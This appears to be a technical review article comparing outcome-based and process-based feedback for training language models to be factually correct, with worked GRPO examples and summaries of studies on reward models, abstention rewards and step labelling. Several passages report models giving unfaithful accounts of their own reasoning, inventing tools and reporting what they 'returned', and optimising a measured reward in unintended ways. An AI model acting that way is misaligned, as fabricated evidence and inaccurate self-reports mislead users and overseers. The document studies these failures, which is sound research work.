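# Process-based and outcome-based feedback for training language models to be factually correct

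## The two kinds of feedback and what factual correctness means

Outcome-based and process-based feedback are two ways of grading a language model's responses in order to train it further. Outcome-based feedback depends only on the final answer, while process-based feedback depends on the individual steps leading to it. The difference matters for factual correctness because a model can reach a right answer through false statements, and a grader who looks only at the answer rewards those statements too.

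Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text. The model gains a great deal of knowledge this way, but it also learns to produce likely text, which can be false.

Developers then train the model further, often by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to the same question, a verifier scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make the better-scoring responses likelier. A verifier is any rule, tool, person or other model that judges a claim, a step or an answer. In mathematics, it may simply compare the final number with an answer key. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the example of a model that attempts one problem eight times. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, the optimiser has no difference in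 scores to learn from.

When no simple rule can score responses, developers often train a reward model to score them, using labelled examples. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from labels for whether the final answer is right, and a process reward model (PRM) learns from labels for individual steps. Developers use either kind to rank responses or to train another model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Each pair consists of two responses or steps for the same prompt, with one marked as better.

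A response's trace consists of its recorded steps, which are the written reasoning, the tool calls and what the tools returned. A response contains a trace error if its final answer is right but at least one step is wrong.

### Where the distinction came from

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Ought, 2022), an essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, places machine learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. Ought was a research organisation then building the AI research assistant Elicit. At the process-based end, people break a task into parts they understand and supervise each reasoning step directly. At the outcome-based end, developers optimise the whole system for its final results. One of the essay's examples of trust in a process is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had not watched many such telescopes succeed, but they expected this one to work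 because they understood its deployment plan and its modules.

Question-answering systems can be trained with outcome-based methods, process-based methods or something in between. In a purely outcome-based approach, developers train one network to turn questions into answers. In a process-based approach, they train separate networks to write search queries, pull relevant extracts from the results and condense them into an answer, each using human demonstrations or feedback for its own task. Stuhlmüller and Byun place WebGPT, OpenAI's early web-searching model, between the two because it learned whichever search strategies led to highly rated final answers.

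Ought had two reasons for preferring process-based feedback. First, for many important questions, such as the effects of a vaccine over decades, nobody can observe the outcome in time to train on it. Second, a system that developers optimise for a measured outcome may raise the measurement in a way nobody wanted. Ought's example closest to factual accuracy is a person trying to find out whether iron supplements will help or hurt them. That person has no correct answer to check against, so they have to ask whether each study addresses the question, whether it is a randomised trial and how biased it might be. Ought also conceded that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric, and that computer vision and language processing had already moved from structured systems to end-to-end ones.

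Stuhlmüller and Byun claimed little originality ("almost no new ideas here") and credited most of what was new to the researchers Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. Later that year at DeepMind, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues ran the first experiments framed in these terms, published as *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) uses the terms "process supervision" and "outcome supervision". According to *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision*, the idea has also been called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", since January 2025.

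Whether a label is process-based or outcome-based depends on the information used to assign it, so labels attached to individual steps can still be outcome-based. Uesato and colleagues trained their ORM with a label after every step, but each label recorded only whether the solution reached the right answer. A human grader can do something similar by approving a step because it led to the right answer. Written reasoning does not make training process-based either, since a developer can have the model write out twenty steps and then grade only the last line.

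### Four properties that are easy to confuse

The question "Which river flows through Hungary's capital?" takes two steps to answer. The capital is Budapest, and the river is the Danube. A model might write four responses. Response A gives Budapest and then the Danube. Response B names Bucharest, Romania's capital, as the capital of Hungary, and then states that the Danube flows through Hungary's capital. Response C gives Budapest and then the Tisza, another large river in Hungary. Response D states only that the model is unsure.

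The answer in a response like these can be true, and so can the steps leading to it. The steps can also be grounded, which means that a given document supports them, and the trace can be faithful, which means that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. "Factually correct" always means true of the world, regardless of what any supplied document contains.

Each property can hold while the other three fail. Response B has a true answer, but its step about Bucharest is false, and any atlas contradicts it. If the model produced "Danube" through a direct association with Hungary, without using Bucharest, the trace is also unfaithful. Response C has a true step but a false answer. The step is ungrounded because no document was supplied, and the trace is also unfaithful if the model had selected "Tisza" before it wrote about Budapest.

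A step can be grounded without being true or faithful. Suppose a user attaches a travel page that wrongly gives Szeged, a city on the Tisza, as the capital of Hungary. A model that repeats the page and answers "the Tisza" has written a grounded but false step, followed by a false answer. If the page played no part in the model's choice of river, the trace is also unfaithful. Lastly, suppose a model's internal computation runs from Hungary to Bucharest to the Dâmbovița, the river that crosses Bucharest. If the model writes down exactly that, with no document behind it, its trace is an accurate record of a mistake. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a trace may reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect.

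Models sometimes reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues gave their model a problem about a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and asked how many masks he uses in two days. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still gave the right answer, 12. This is common in harder mathematics. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a benchmark on which invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% for a set of olympiad-level problems.

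An answer can be grounded in the supplied evidence without being true, or true without being grounded in it. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) reviews earlier findings that models sometimes accept fluent but false evidence, and sometimes keep a wrong answer from memory when the supplied evidence is right.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to check, because it can't be judged from the text alone. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The answer was true and the method was sound, but the model had not used it.

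The result was different for a question similar to the river question, which asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found an internal representation of Texas, and when they replaced it with one of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Nwadike and colleagues recommend testing written steps in the same way, by changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes.

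### How the terms blur

Researchers often use one word for several of these properties. Lee and Hockenmaier call the literature's terminology "highly unstandardized" and note that "faithfulness" most often means consistency with the query and the earlier steps, but elsewhere means an accurate account of the model's internal reasoning. The scoring rubric in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) has a single five-point scale, "factuality", on which every step must be both factually correct and grounded in the problem. OpenAI calls logical mistakes in mathematics "hallucinations". Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, define a "factuality" reward that is +1 when the supplied evidence entails a sentence, 0 when the evidence is neutral and −1 when it contradicts the sentence. The sentence about Szeged would earn +1 if the faulty travel page were the evidence.

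Slipping between the two criteria changes results. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) define both formally in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Under the groundedness criterion, an answer counts as a hallucination if the reference answer doesn't support every claim in it. Under their factual criterion, it counts only if a claim contradicts the reference or if a specific claim, such as a date or a name, is untrue. The results differ when a correct answer adds a true detail that isn't in the reference. If the reference is "the Danube" and a model answers "the Danube, which also flows through Vienna", the answer is a hallucination under the groundedness criterion but not under the factual one.

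To see how much this matters, the researchers had people label 900 question-and-answer pairs for factual correctness and compared their labels with those of automatic methods, including seven language models acting as judges. Two people labelling the same 300 pairs agreed strongly (a kappa of 0.808, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The automatic methods agreed with people substantially less. Rewriting the judge's instructions to ask whether an answer was factually correct, instead of whether the reference supported it, improved agreement for most combinations of judge and answering model.

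Their factual criterion still depends on the reference, so a true answer that contradicts a mistaken reference would fail it. What a reported gain in "factuality" means therefore depends on what the verifier checked answers against. If it used only a supplied document, the gain is in groundedness, and it is a gain in truth only as far as the document is true.

### How each kind of feedback grades the four responses

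The table grades the river responses under one outcome-based rule and two process-based ones. The outcome reward is the usual 1 for a matching final answer and 0 for anything else. The sentence scores follow Li and Ng's scheme, assuming the evidence correctly describes Budapest and the Danube. The last column follows the labelling rule of Uesato and colleagues, whose annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution. Steps before that mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect.

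| Response | Text | Outcome reward | Score for each sentence | Label for "steps so far" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hungary's capital is Budapest. The river through Hungary's capital is the Danube. | 1 | +1, +1 | correct, correct |
| B | Hungary's capital is Bucharest. The river through Hungary's capital is the Danube. | 1 | −1, +1 | incorrect, incorrect |
| C | Hungary's capital is Budapest. The river through Hungary's capital is the Tisza. | 0 | +1, −1 | correct, incorrect |
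| D | I am not sure which river it is. | 0 | 0 | no clear label |

The outcome reward is the same for A and B, and the same for C's false answer and D's admission of doubt. Both process-based rules penalize the Bucharest error, and they differ in how they score B's second sentence, which is true on its own but follows a mistake. "Grading the steps" can therefore mean checking whether each statement is true, or whether the reasoning is still sound at that point. The second check suits a mathematical derivation, where later lines depend on earlier ones, but for facts it withholds credit from true statements that follow a mistake.

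### From scores to training: the GRPO advantage

Scores affect a model only through an algorithm that turns them into changes in its parameters. A widely used one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, introduced. For each question the model writes a group of responses, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each response from its reward:

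advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage measures how much better or worse a response scored than the others in its group, and it determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages that response. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Other terms in the algorithm limit how far the model moves in one update.

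The river responses have answer rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation of the group are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Under outcome-based feedback, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces B's false sentence about Bucharest as strongly as A's true sentence about Budapest, and penalizes C's true sentence about Budapest as strongly as its false one about the Tisza. GRPO uses whatever rewards the verifier supplies and, as Bay and Yearick put it, "does not decide truth by itself".

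Dividing by the standard deviation can make this worse. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the advantages grow when nearly all responses to a question are right, or nearly all are wrong, because the standard deviation is then small. If B were the only one of the four responses to end with the Danube, its advantage would be about +1.73, and every word in its false sentence would get the same advantage.

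When every response in a group gets the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and the question gives no training signal. Bay and Yearick calculate that this would happen to 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates. This can leave factual errors uncorrected. For example, once every response ends with the Danube, outcome-based feedback gives no training signal, even if half of the responses still wrongly place Hungary's government in Bucharest.

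*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) refines the claim that every token of a response gets the same value. When several responses open with identical words, their advantages on those words combine. Under mild assumptions, this is equivalent to scoring the shared opening by the average reward of the responses that contain it. A and C share the sentence about Budapest, so their +1 and −1 cancel to 0 there. "Bucharest" appears only in B, so it keeps B's +1. In this group, the update directly reinforces the false capital and gives the true one no net reinforcement.

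The example is extreme because it has only four responses. In a larger group, responses that start from Budapest would probably reach the Danube more often than those that start from Bucharest, so the averages would favour Budapest. Outcome-based feedback reinforces a true step to the extent that the step makes the right answer more likely. If a model recalls the Danube equally well after either capital, the feedback favours neither on average.

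*DeepSeekMath* also includes a process-based version of GRPO. A PRM scores each step, and the algorithm normalises all the step scores in the group by their mean and standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and every later one. Applying this formula to the sentence scores in the table above gives the following advantages, shown next to the outcome-based ones.

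| Response | Outcome-based: first sentence | Outcome-based: second sentence | Process-based: first sentence | Process-based: second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Budapest, Danube) | +1 | +1 | +1.62 | +0.81 |
| B (Bucharest, Danube) | +1 | +1 | −0.65 | +0.81 |
| C (Budapest, Tisza) | −1 | −1 | −0.65 | −1.46 |
| D (unsure) | −1 | none | −0.32 | none |

Training now discourages the sentence about Bucharest, and it discourages D's admission of doubt much less than C's false answer. But C's true sentence about Budapest receives −0.65, the same as B's false sentence, even though the verifier scored C's sentence +1 and B's −1. This happens because the formula also counts C's later mistake against its opening sentence.

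## What rewarding only the final answer teaches about facts

Outcome-based feedback gives a model a single score for each response, so what the model learns about facts depends on how the verifier determines that score and which parts of the response it ignores.

### How a verifier grades an answer

The simplest verifiers compare text. Li and Ng give a reward of 1 only when the final answer fully matches the reference. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) used a looser rule for TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, and accepted any answer that contained the reference or one of its listed aliases. If the reference is "the Danube", full matching wrongly rejects "the River Danube", and the looser rule wrongly accepts "either the Tisza or the Danube".

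Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, had another language model judge TriviaQA answers because exact matching can reject correct ones. For example, one question asks which country the Malaysian town of Limbang splits in two, and the reference answer is "Abode of Peace", an alias of Brunei. A model that answers "Brunei" is right but fails the match.

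The choice of verifier can also change what a model learns. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. With a language model as the verifier, the trained model answered 19.4% of test questions wrongly. With a simple rule as the verifier, that figure fell to 3.6%, but only because the model had almost stopped answering, and its share of right answers was about zero. This probably happened because the rule marked many right answers as wrong, so answering earned less reward on average than saying "I don't know".

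Even a perfect verifier of final answers would leave most of the response ungraded. Atmakuru and Goyal took 200 responses with correct answers from each of six models on each of two datasets, and had GPT-4.1-mini check every sentence of the reasoning. Depending on the model and dataset, 27% to 55% of the sentences contained a false statement. Atmakuru and Goyal had already drawn false statements from these responses for the experiment described next, so the rate among all correct responses is probably lower. Even so, errors in the reasoning seem to be at least as much of a problem for factual questions as for mathematics.

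### False statements inside rewarded responses

Atmakuru and Goyal illustrate the problem with a question whose answer is Mount Everest. Before answering, the model writes that Everest is in Arizona and is 3,000 metres tall, then retracts both statements. Because the final answer is right, training reinforces both false statements along with everything else the model wrote.

To test whether such statements persist, they trained four Qwen3 models, Olmo-3-7B-Think and OLMoE-1B-7B with GRPO. They used eight responses per question and 3,609 training questions per dataset. For TriviaQA, they started from the developers' finished models. For QuALITY, a set of questions about books and articles, they first trained each model on the texts and on worked examples, then had it answer from memory.

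For each training question that had drawn both right and wrong answers, the researchers picked one response with a right answer. GPT-4.1-mini looked for a false statement in its reasoning, checking against the source text or the web, and turned it into a multiple-choice question with the false statement as one of four options. A model's recall is how often it picks that option. The memorization score of a false statement is:

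memorization score = average recall after the update − recall just before the update

"The update" here is the training step that used the response. The researchers measured recall on copies of the model saved during training. The table gives scores averaged over the six models, in percentage points.

| Where the false statement came from | QuALITY | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with right answers | +5.66 | +4.01 |
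| Responses to questions outside the training set | +0.47 | −0.13 |
| Responses with wrong answers | −0.17 | −1.98 |
| Responses with right answers, statement later retracted | not measured | +3.83 |
| Responses with right answers, statement never retracted | not measured | +3.91 |

Across both datasets, recall of rewarded false statements rose by 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 for statements that received no training signal. The questions outside the training set rule out a general drift in how the models answer, but they can't show that the reward caused the rise, because the models never trained on them. The models did train on responses with wrong answers, and the false statements in those responses generally became no more likely, and on TriviaQA less likely, so the rise depends on whether the false statement came with a right answer.

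Retracting a false statement made almost no difference, and the gap between retracted and unretracted statements was not statistically significant for any model. The labels for which statements the model had retracted were 87% to 91% accurate in a manual check, but errors of that size would shrink a real difference by only about a fifth. GRPO would be expected to produce this result because it assigns a single advantage to each response, which reinforces the false statement and its retraction equally. Exploring a wrong path and turning back is useful in mathematics, but on a factual question the model can learn the false statement it made along the way.

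The effect was strongest on hard questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this may be because GRPO gives larger advantages to rare successes. A right answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 when it is the only right one among eight responses, but about +0.38 when seven of the eight are right. Models may also have learned less about the subjects of hard questions, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

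Changing the algorithm didn't remove the problem. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that estimates advantages differently, gave similar scores. A penalty for drifting from the starting model lowered the QuALITY score by only 0.52 points, and the models still recalled the false statements after a second pass through the training questions. Accuracy on test questions rose over the two passes, by an average of 8.93 points on QuALITY and 3.22 on TriviaQA, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

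The multiple-choice format limits what we can conclude from these numbers. Before the update, the models already picked the false statement between 35% and 80% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. On QuALITY the other three options were also false, so a higher score means a stronger preference for one falsehood over others. The researchers point out that a model that picks a statement from a list wouldn't necessarily write it unprompted. They also measured the probability of the model generating the false statement in reply to the original question, which is closer to ordinary use. This probability rose sharply at the update and stayed higher, but an unlikely statement can become several times more likely and still be rare.

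A small manual check on TriviaQA gives more direct evidence. Of the 200 multiple-choice questions checked, 39 happened to include the true answer as an option. On those 39, the number of times the model chose the true answer fell from 27 to 15 during the first pass through the training data, while the number of times it chose the false statement rose from 8 to 14.

In another version of the test, the researchers replaced one option with "None of the above". The models chose it 7.23 percentage points less often after the update, while the rate barely changed for questions outside the training set. Atmakuru and Goyal's term for this is a fall in abstention, but the result shows more directly that the models had become worse at rejecting the falsehood, because choosing "None of the above" means claiming that the other options are wrong, not admitting ignorance.

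### Whether training for reasoning raises factual errors

Atmakuru and Goyal measured the same models before and after training, whereas most of the earlier evidence compares different released models. Li and Ng, for example, tested twelve models on three benchmarks, pairing each of six ordinary models with a reasoning model. On TruthfulQA and HalluQA, the models wrote answers, and other language models judged whether they were true. On HaluEval, the models had to choose the correct answer from two options. The reasoning models made many more errors than the ordinary ones on all three benchmarks.

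The researchers then examined 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, had not. Most of R1's errors came from incorrect reasoning steps. The sample contains only questions on which R1 did worse, so it can't show how often reasoning corrected V3's errors.

The survey doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either. In four of the six pairs, the reasoning model is distilled, meaning its developers trained it to imitate text written by DeepSeek-R1. These models received no reinforcement learning themselves, so their errors can't be a direct result of it. The errors may come from writing long reasoning, from imitating facts that the smaller model doesn't know, or from something else in the training data. Only DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B provide direct evidence about reinforcement learning, and each differs from its partner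 in more than one way.

Li and Ng also offer a mathematical explanation, in three theorems. The first concerns a model that answers a question correctly with probability *p* and gets a reward of 1 or 0. A wrong response contributes nothing to the update, and a right one contributes a push of size *g*. The average push is then *pg*, and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)*g*². The theorem states that this variance is extremely high when *p* is small, but *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at *p* = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as *p* falls. What grows is the noise relative to the average, as the proof itself notes:

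standard deviation / mean = √((1 − *p*) / *p*)

| Probability of a right answer | Variance, in units of *g*² | Standard deviation / mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | about 10 |

With that correction, the theorem explains why learning on hard questions is slow and erratic, but not why a model would learn falsehoods, because noise has no particular direction. In GRPO, unlike the method in the proof, wrong responses affect the update whenever another response in the group is right. With eight responses and *p* = 0.01, however, about 92% of groups contain no right answer.

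According to the second theorem, a model has to keep its outputs fairly random to find rewarded answers, which raises the risk of false statements. The proof assumes a minimum level of exploration rather than deriving it from the reward. Training can also make outputs less random, and Atmakuru and Goyal used questions outside the training set partly to control for that. The third theorem shows that a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal to change. This is true of a 1/0 reward, and it explains how existing errors survive training, but not how training adds new ones. Atmakuru and Goyal's results supply a more direct mechanism, in which rewarding a right answer also reinforces the false statements that accompany it. Li and Ng's remedy, a training method called FSPO, checks each sentence of the reasoning as well as the answer.

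Yao and colleagues reached a more favourable view of reinforcement learning when they grouped reasoning models by how they were trained. They tested the models on TriviaQA and on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions, without giving them any documents.

| Training | Models tested | Change in accuracy from the ordinary counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | Rose on both benchmarks for all four, by 0.6 to 4.7 points |
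| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | Fell on TriviaQA for all three, by 5.6 to 29.9 points, and on SimpleQA for two |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 5 | Average over both benchmarks fell for all five, by 0.4 to 9.6 points |

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example responses, which here contain long reasoning. Most of the models in the last group are distilled, so the two surveys' results match for distilled models. Their results differ for DeepSeek-R1. It made more errors than DeepSeek-V3 on Li and Ng's benchmarks, but it was more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 on the benchmarks Yao and colleagues used, by 4.7 points on SimpleQA and 2.2 points on TriviaQA.

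The disagreement may come partly from differences in the questions. SimpleQA and TriviaQA mostly test whether a model can recall a fact, and long reasoning gives it more chances to do so. TruthfulQA uses questions that invite common misconceptions, and HaluEval presents a plausible false answer next to the true one. On these questions, a bad reasoning step can lead the model away from a correct answer it would otherwise have given.

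The measures differ too. Yao and colleagues report accuracy, which scores "I don't know" the same as a false answer. Training that makes a model answer more often can raise both its accuracy and its number of false answers. Wei and colleagues observed this when they trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward that didn't distinguish abstaining from being wrong. On questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, without retrieved documents, right answers rose from 40.1% to 42.8% and wrong answers from 44.5% to 57.2%, because the model no longer abstained. The gains Yao and colleagues found therefore show better recall of facts, but they don't establish that the models made fewer false statements.

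The accuracy losses in models trained only by reinforcement learning also do not necessarily show false beliefs. Some of these models repeated the same reasoning until they reached the length limit. Yao and colleagues found this in 14.7% of the wrong TriviaQA answers from DeepMath-Zero, whose accuracy had dropped by 20.1 points. Such repetition would account for at most about half of the drop.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that comparing released models can't settle the question. Their "before" and "after" for Qwen3-32B are the same model with its reasoning turned off and on, so the comparison tests the effect of writing out reasoning, not of training. The most reasonable reading of the two surveys is that reinforcement learning can improve recall when it follows good supervised fine-tuning, but that neither long reasoning nor reinforcement learning reliably makes a model more truthful.

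### Invented tools

A model that can call tools may also make up a tool and report what it "returned", which puts false evidence in its trace. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Reasoning Trap* with requests that a model could fulfil only with a particular tool, such as giving the current time in a named village. In one condition the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response in both was to admit that it couldn't answer.

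In their main experiment, they trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools, with the same data, reward and settings. One version had to write out its reasoning before acting, and the other called tools directly. The first two columns of figures below show how often the model invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

| Model | No tools available | Only an irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
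|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the rise is more closely associated with the reasoning step than with reinforcement learning in general. Their comparison is better controlled than the surveys of released models, but the version with reasoning also improved far more during training, with its score rising by 0.23 compared with 0.06 for the other version. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how far training had progressed. Comparing the two versions at equal scores would separate the effect of reasoning from that of training progress.

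Other results suggest that written reasoning alone has a smaller effect. When no tools were available, turning on reasoning raised the rate of invented tools from 4.1% to 5.4% in Qwen3-8B and from 5.1% to 8.8% in Qwen3-32B. But training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics, with no tools involved, also made it invent tools more often, so the problem isn't just overuse of a skill that the training rewarded. Explicitly telling the trained model not to use unavailable tools lowered its rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%.

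### Error rates of released models

Error rates depend heavily on the questions. Aigazine, an online outlet, reports OpenAI's own figures for prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. A model with web access graded the responses. About 1.1% of claims were incorrect for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Because a response can contain many claims, the share of responses with at least one major error was higher, at 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8% respectively.

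On four benchmarks of factual questions, by contrast, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave false answers 28.3% of the time on average, compared with 32.7% for its predecessor, o3. All of these models are now several releases old. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in July and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, so the older figures shouldn't be taken as the error rates of current models.

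### Why a 1/0 reward favours guessing

Outcome-based feedback can also encourage false answers directly, by making a guess worth more than saying "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

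Pretraining makes some errors of this kind likely. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't infer it from other facts. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could in principle teach the model to answer "I don't know", but the usual scoring discourages this.

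Under a 1/0 reward, a guess that is right with probability *p* earns *p* on average, while "I don't know" always earns 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero, even for a birthday guessed at random, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. GRPO with this reward never favours "I don't know" either. A group containing only wrong answers and abstentions gives no training signal, because every response earns 0. If one guess happens to be right, training reinforces it and discourages the abstentions.

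Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on benchmarks, most of which score answers this way. *Nature* has since published a version of the study. A November 2026 Georgia Tech article, *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, describes the study's proposal of "open rubrics", which show the model how each kind of response will be scored.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. With +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the expected reward for answering is:

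*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

This is positive only when *p* is above 0.5, so the model does better by abstaining when it is less than 50% confident. If the penalty for a wrong answer is λ instead of 1, the break-even confidence is λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 3 raises it to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

To act on such a threshold, a model needs to estimate how likely it is to be right, and its training may have weakened that ability. Yao and colleagues asked each model every question ten times and compared how often it repeated its most common answer with how often that answer was right. The average gap between the two was 0.183 for the reasoning model Qwen3-14B and about 0.11 for its base model. GLM-4-Z1-32B, which was trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, had a smaller gap than its base model.

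### Rewards that make room for "I don't know"

Wei and colleagues tested the three-way reward against one that gave −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions. They trained the models with GRPO on CRAG. The table shows the results for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with retrieved documents.

| Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| +1 right, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
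| +1 right, 0 abstained, −1 wrong | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three-way reward halved the share of wrong answers compared with the two-way reward, but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. On net, about five of every six additional abstentions replaced a wrong answer. Averaged over four benchmarks, accuracy fell further, by 7.8 points, but the share of wrong answers fell from 47.7% to 18.8%.

The researchers' main measure is a "truthfulness" score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The three-way reward trains for this same quantity, so the separate rates are more informative than the score. The method also did well when the researchers changed the score to penalize abstentions and when they used three different language models as judges.

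The model abstained more often when the reward for abstaining was higher, as the arithmetic predicts. With a reward of −0.5, which lowers the break-even confidence to 25%, it abstained on 15.4% of questions. It abstained on 24.0% with a reward of 0, and on 33.7% with a reward of +0.5, which raises the break-even confidence to 75%.

All of these rewards are still outcome-based, so errors in the trace don't affect them. Wei and colleagues also tried three ways of adding a reward for reasoning quality. The answer reward alone gave a truthfulness score of 37.2, while the three combined rewards gave scores from 35.6 to 37.0. Simply adding the reasoning reward raised the reasoning score from 56.6 to 59.1, but the other two methods lowered it. The untrained model's abstentions had scored 0% for reasoning quality, so this kind of reward may discourage abstaining. The test covers only three simple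 formulas on one model, which is too little to judge process-based feedback in general.

A large penalty for wrong answers may lead the model to stop answering altogether. According to the analysis in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), training should favour answering as long as the penalty λ is below *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often the model is right when it answers. This is the break-even rule above, applied to the model's average success rate.

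They tested the rule on grade-school mathematics with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered. The rule puts the limit at a penalty of about 2.3. With a penalty of about 9, the model answered at most 3% of problems by the end of both runs, whereas an ideal model would have kept answering those on which it was more than 90% sure. With a penalty of about 3, slightly over the predicted limit, the model kept answering in the only run. This is a small test on one small model, and it concerns calculation more than recall of facts.

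The race in the title explains how a model can keep making attempts when the penalty is above the limit. Training makes the attempts more accurate, which raises the penalty at which they can continue, but at first it also makes them rarer. The attempts continue only if accuracy improves before they disappear. The clearest evidence comes from logic problems in which the model had to state whether a conclusion followed from given rules. One answer earned a guaranteed reward without proof, while the other earned a larger reward only if a checker accepted the supporting work.

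Bottman and Oblomkov compared this reward with a "lottery" that rewarded the second answer at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The two gave the same average reward at the start, but the lottery's did not rise as the model improved. In nine matched pairs of runs below the predicted threshold, five of the models trained with the checker kept giving the second answer where it was right, and two were borderline. All nine trained with the lottery collapsed into giving the unproven answer.

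The collapsed models still had the information they needed to answer correctly. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity to tell whether a conclusion followed from the rules. In the ten collapsed models they examined, the classifier still ranked a randomly chosen pair of problems correctly 92% to 99% of the time, even though each model now gave the same answer to nearly every problem.

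## Human labels for reasoning steps and the comparisons in mathematics

Checking a final answer can't show which sentence of a response is false, so the most direct remedy is for people to read the steps. Researchers began with mathematics, where a reader can usually check a step against the problem and the earlier lines without looking anything up. Two early studies, by DeepMind in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023, defined the main questions in the debate. Their models are long out of date, and later work has confirmed some of their conclusions and weakened others.

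### How people label steps

Uesato and colleagues showed each annotator a problem, a reference solution and a solution written by the model. The annotator marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right solution. All steps before the marked one were labelled correct, and the marked step and all later ones were labelled incorrect.

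Steps after the first mistake are hard to judge on their own. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a solution that calculates x = 2 when the right value is 3. The algebra that follows may be valid but still produce wrong values. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses labels that mark the first mistake for the same reason.

The rule works less well when a model notices and corrects its own mistake, as reasoning models often do. The correction comes after the mistake, so the rule labels it incorrect too. Automatic labels can have the opposite problem. According to *Beyond the First Error* (2025), a later correction can make a wrong step look right.

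Only 21 of DeepMind's 91 candidate annotators passed a test that required them to find the first wrong step in at least three of four solutions. The researchers later discarded the work of four who disagreed too often with the others. The remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, though this figure is slightly inflated because the researchers had used the same problems to decide whom to keep.

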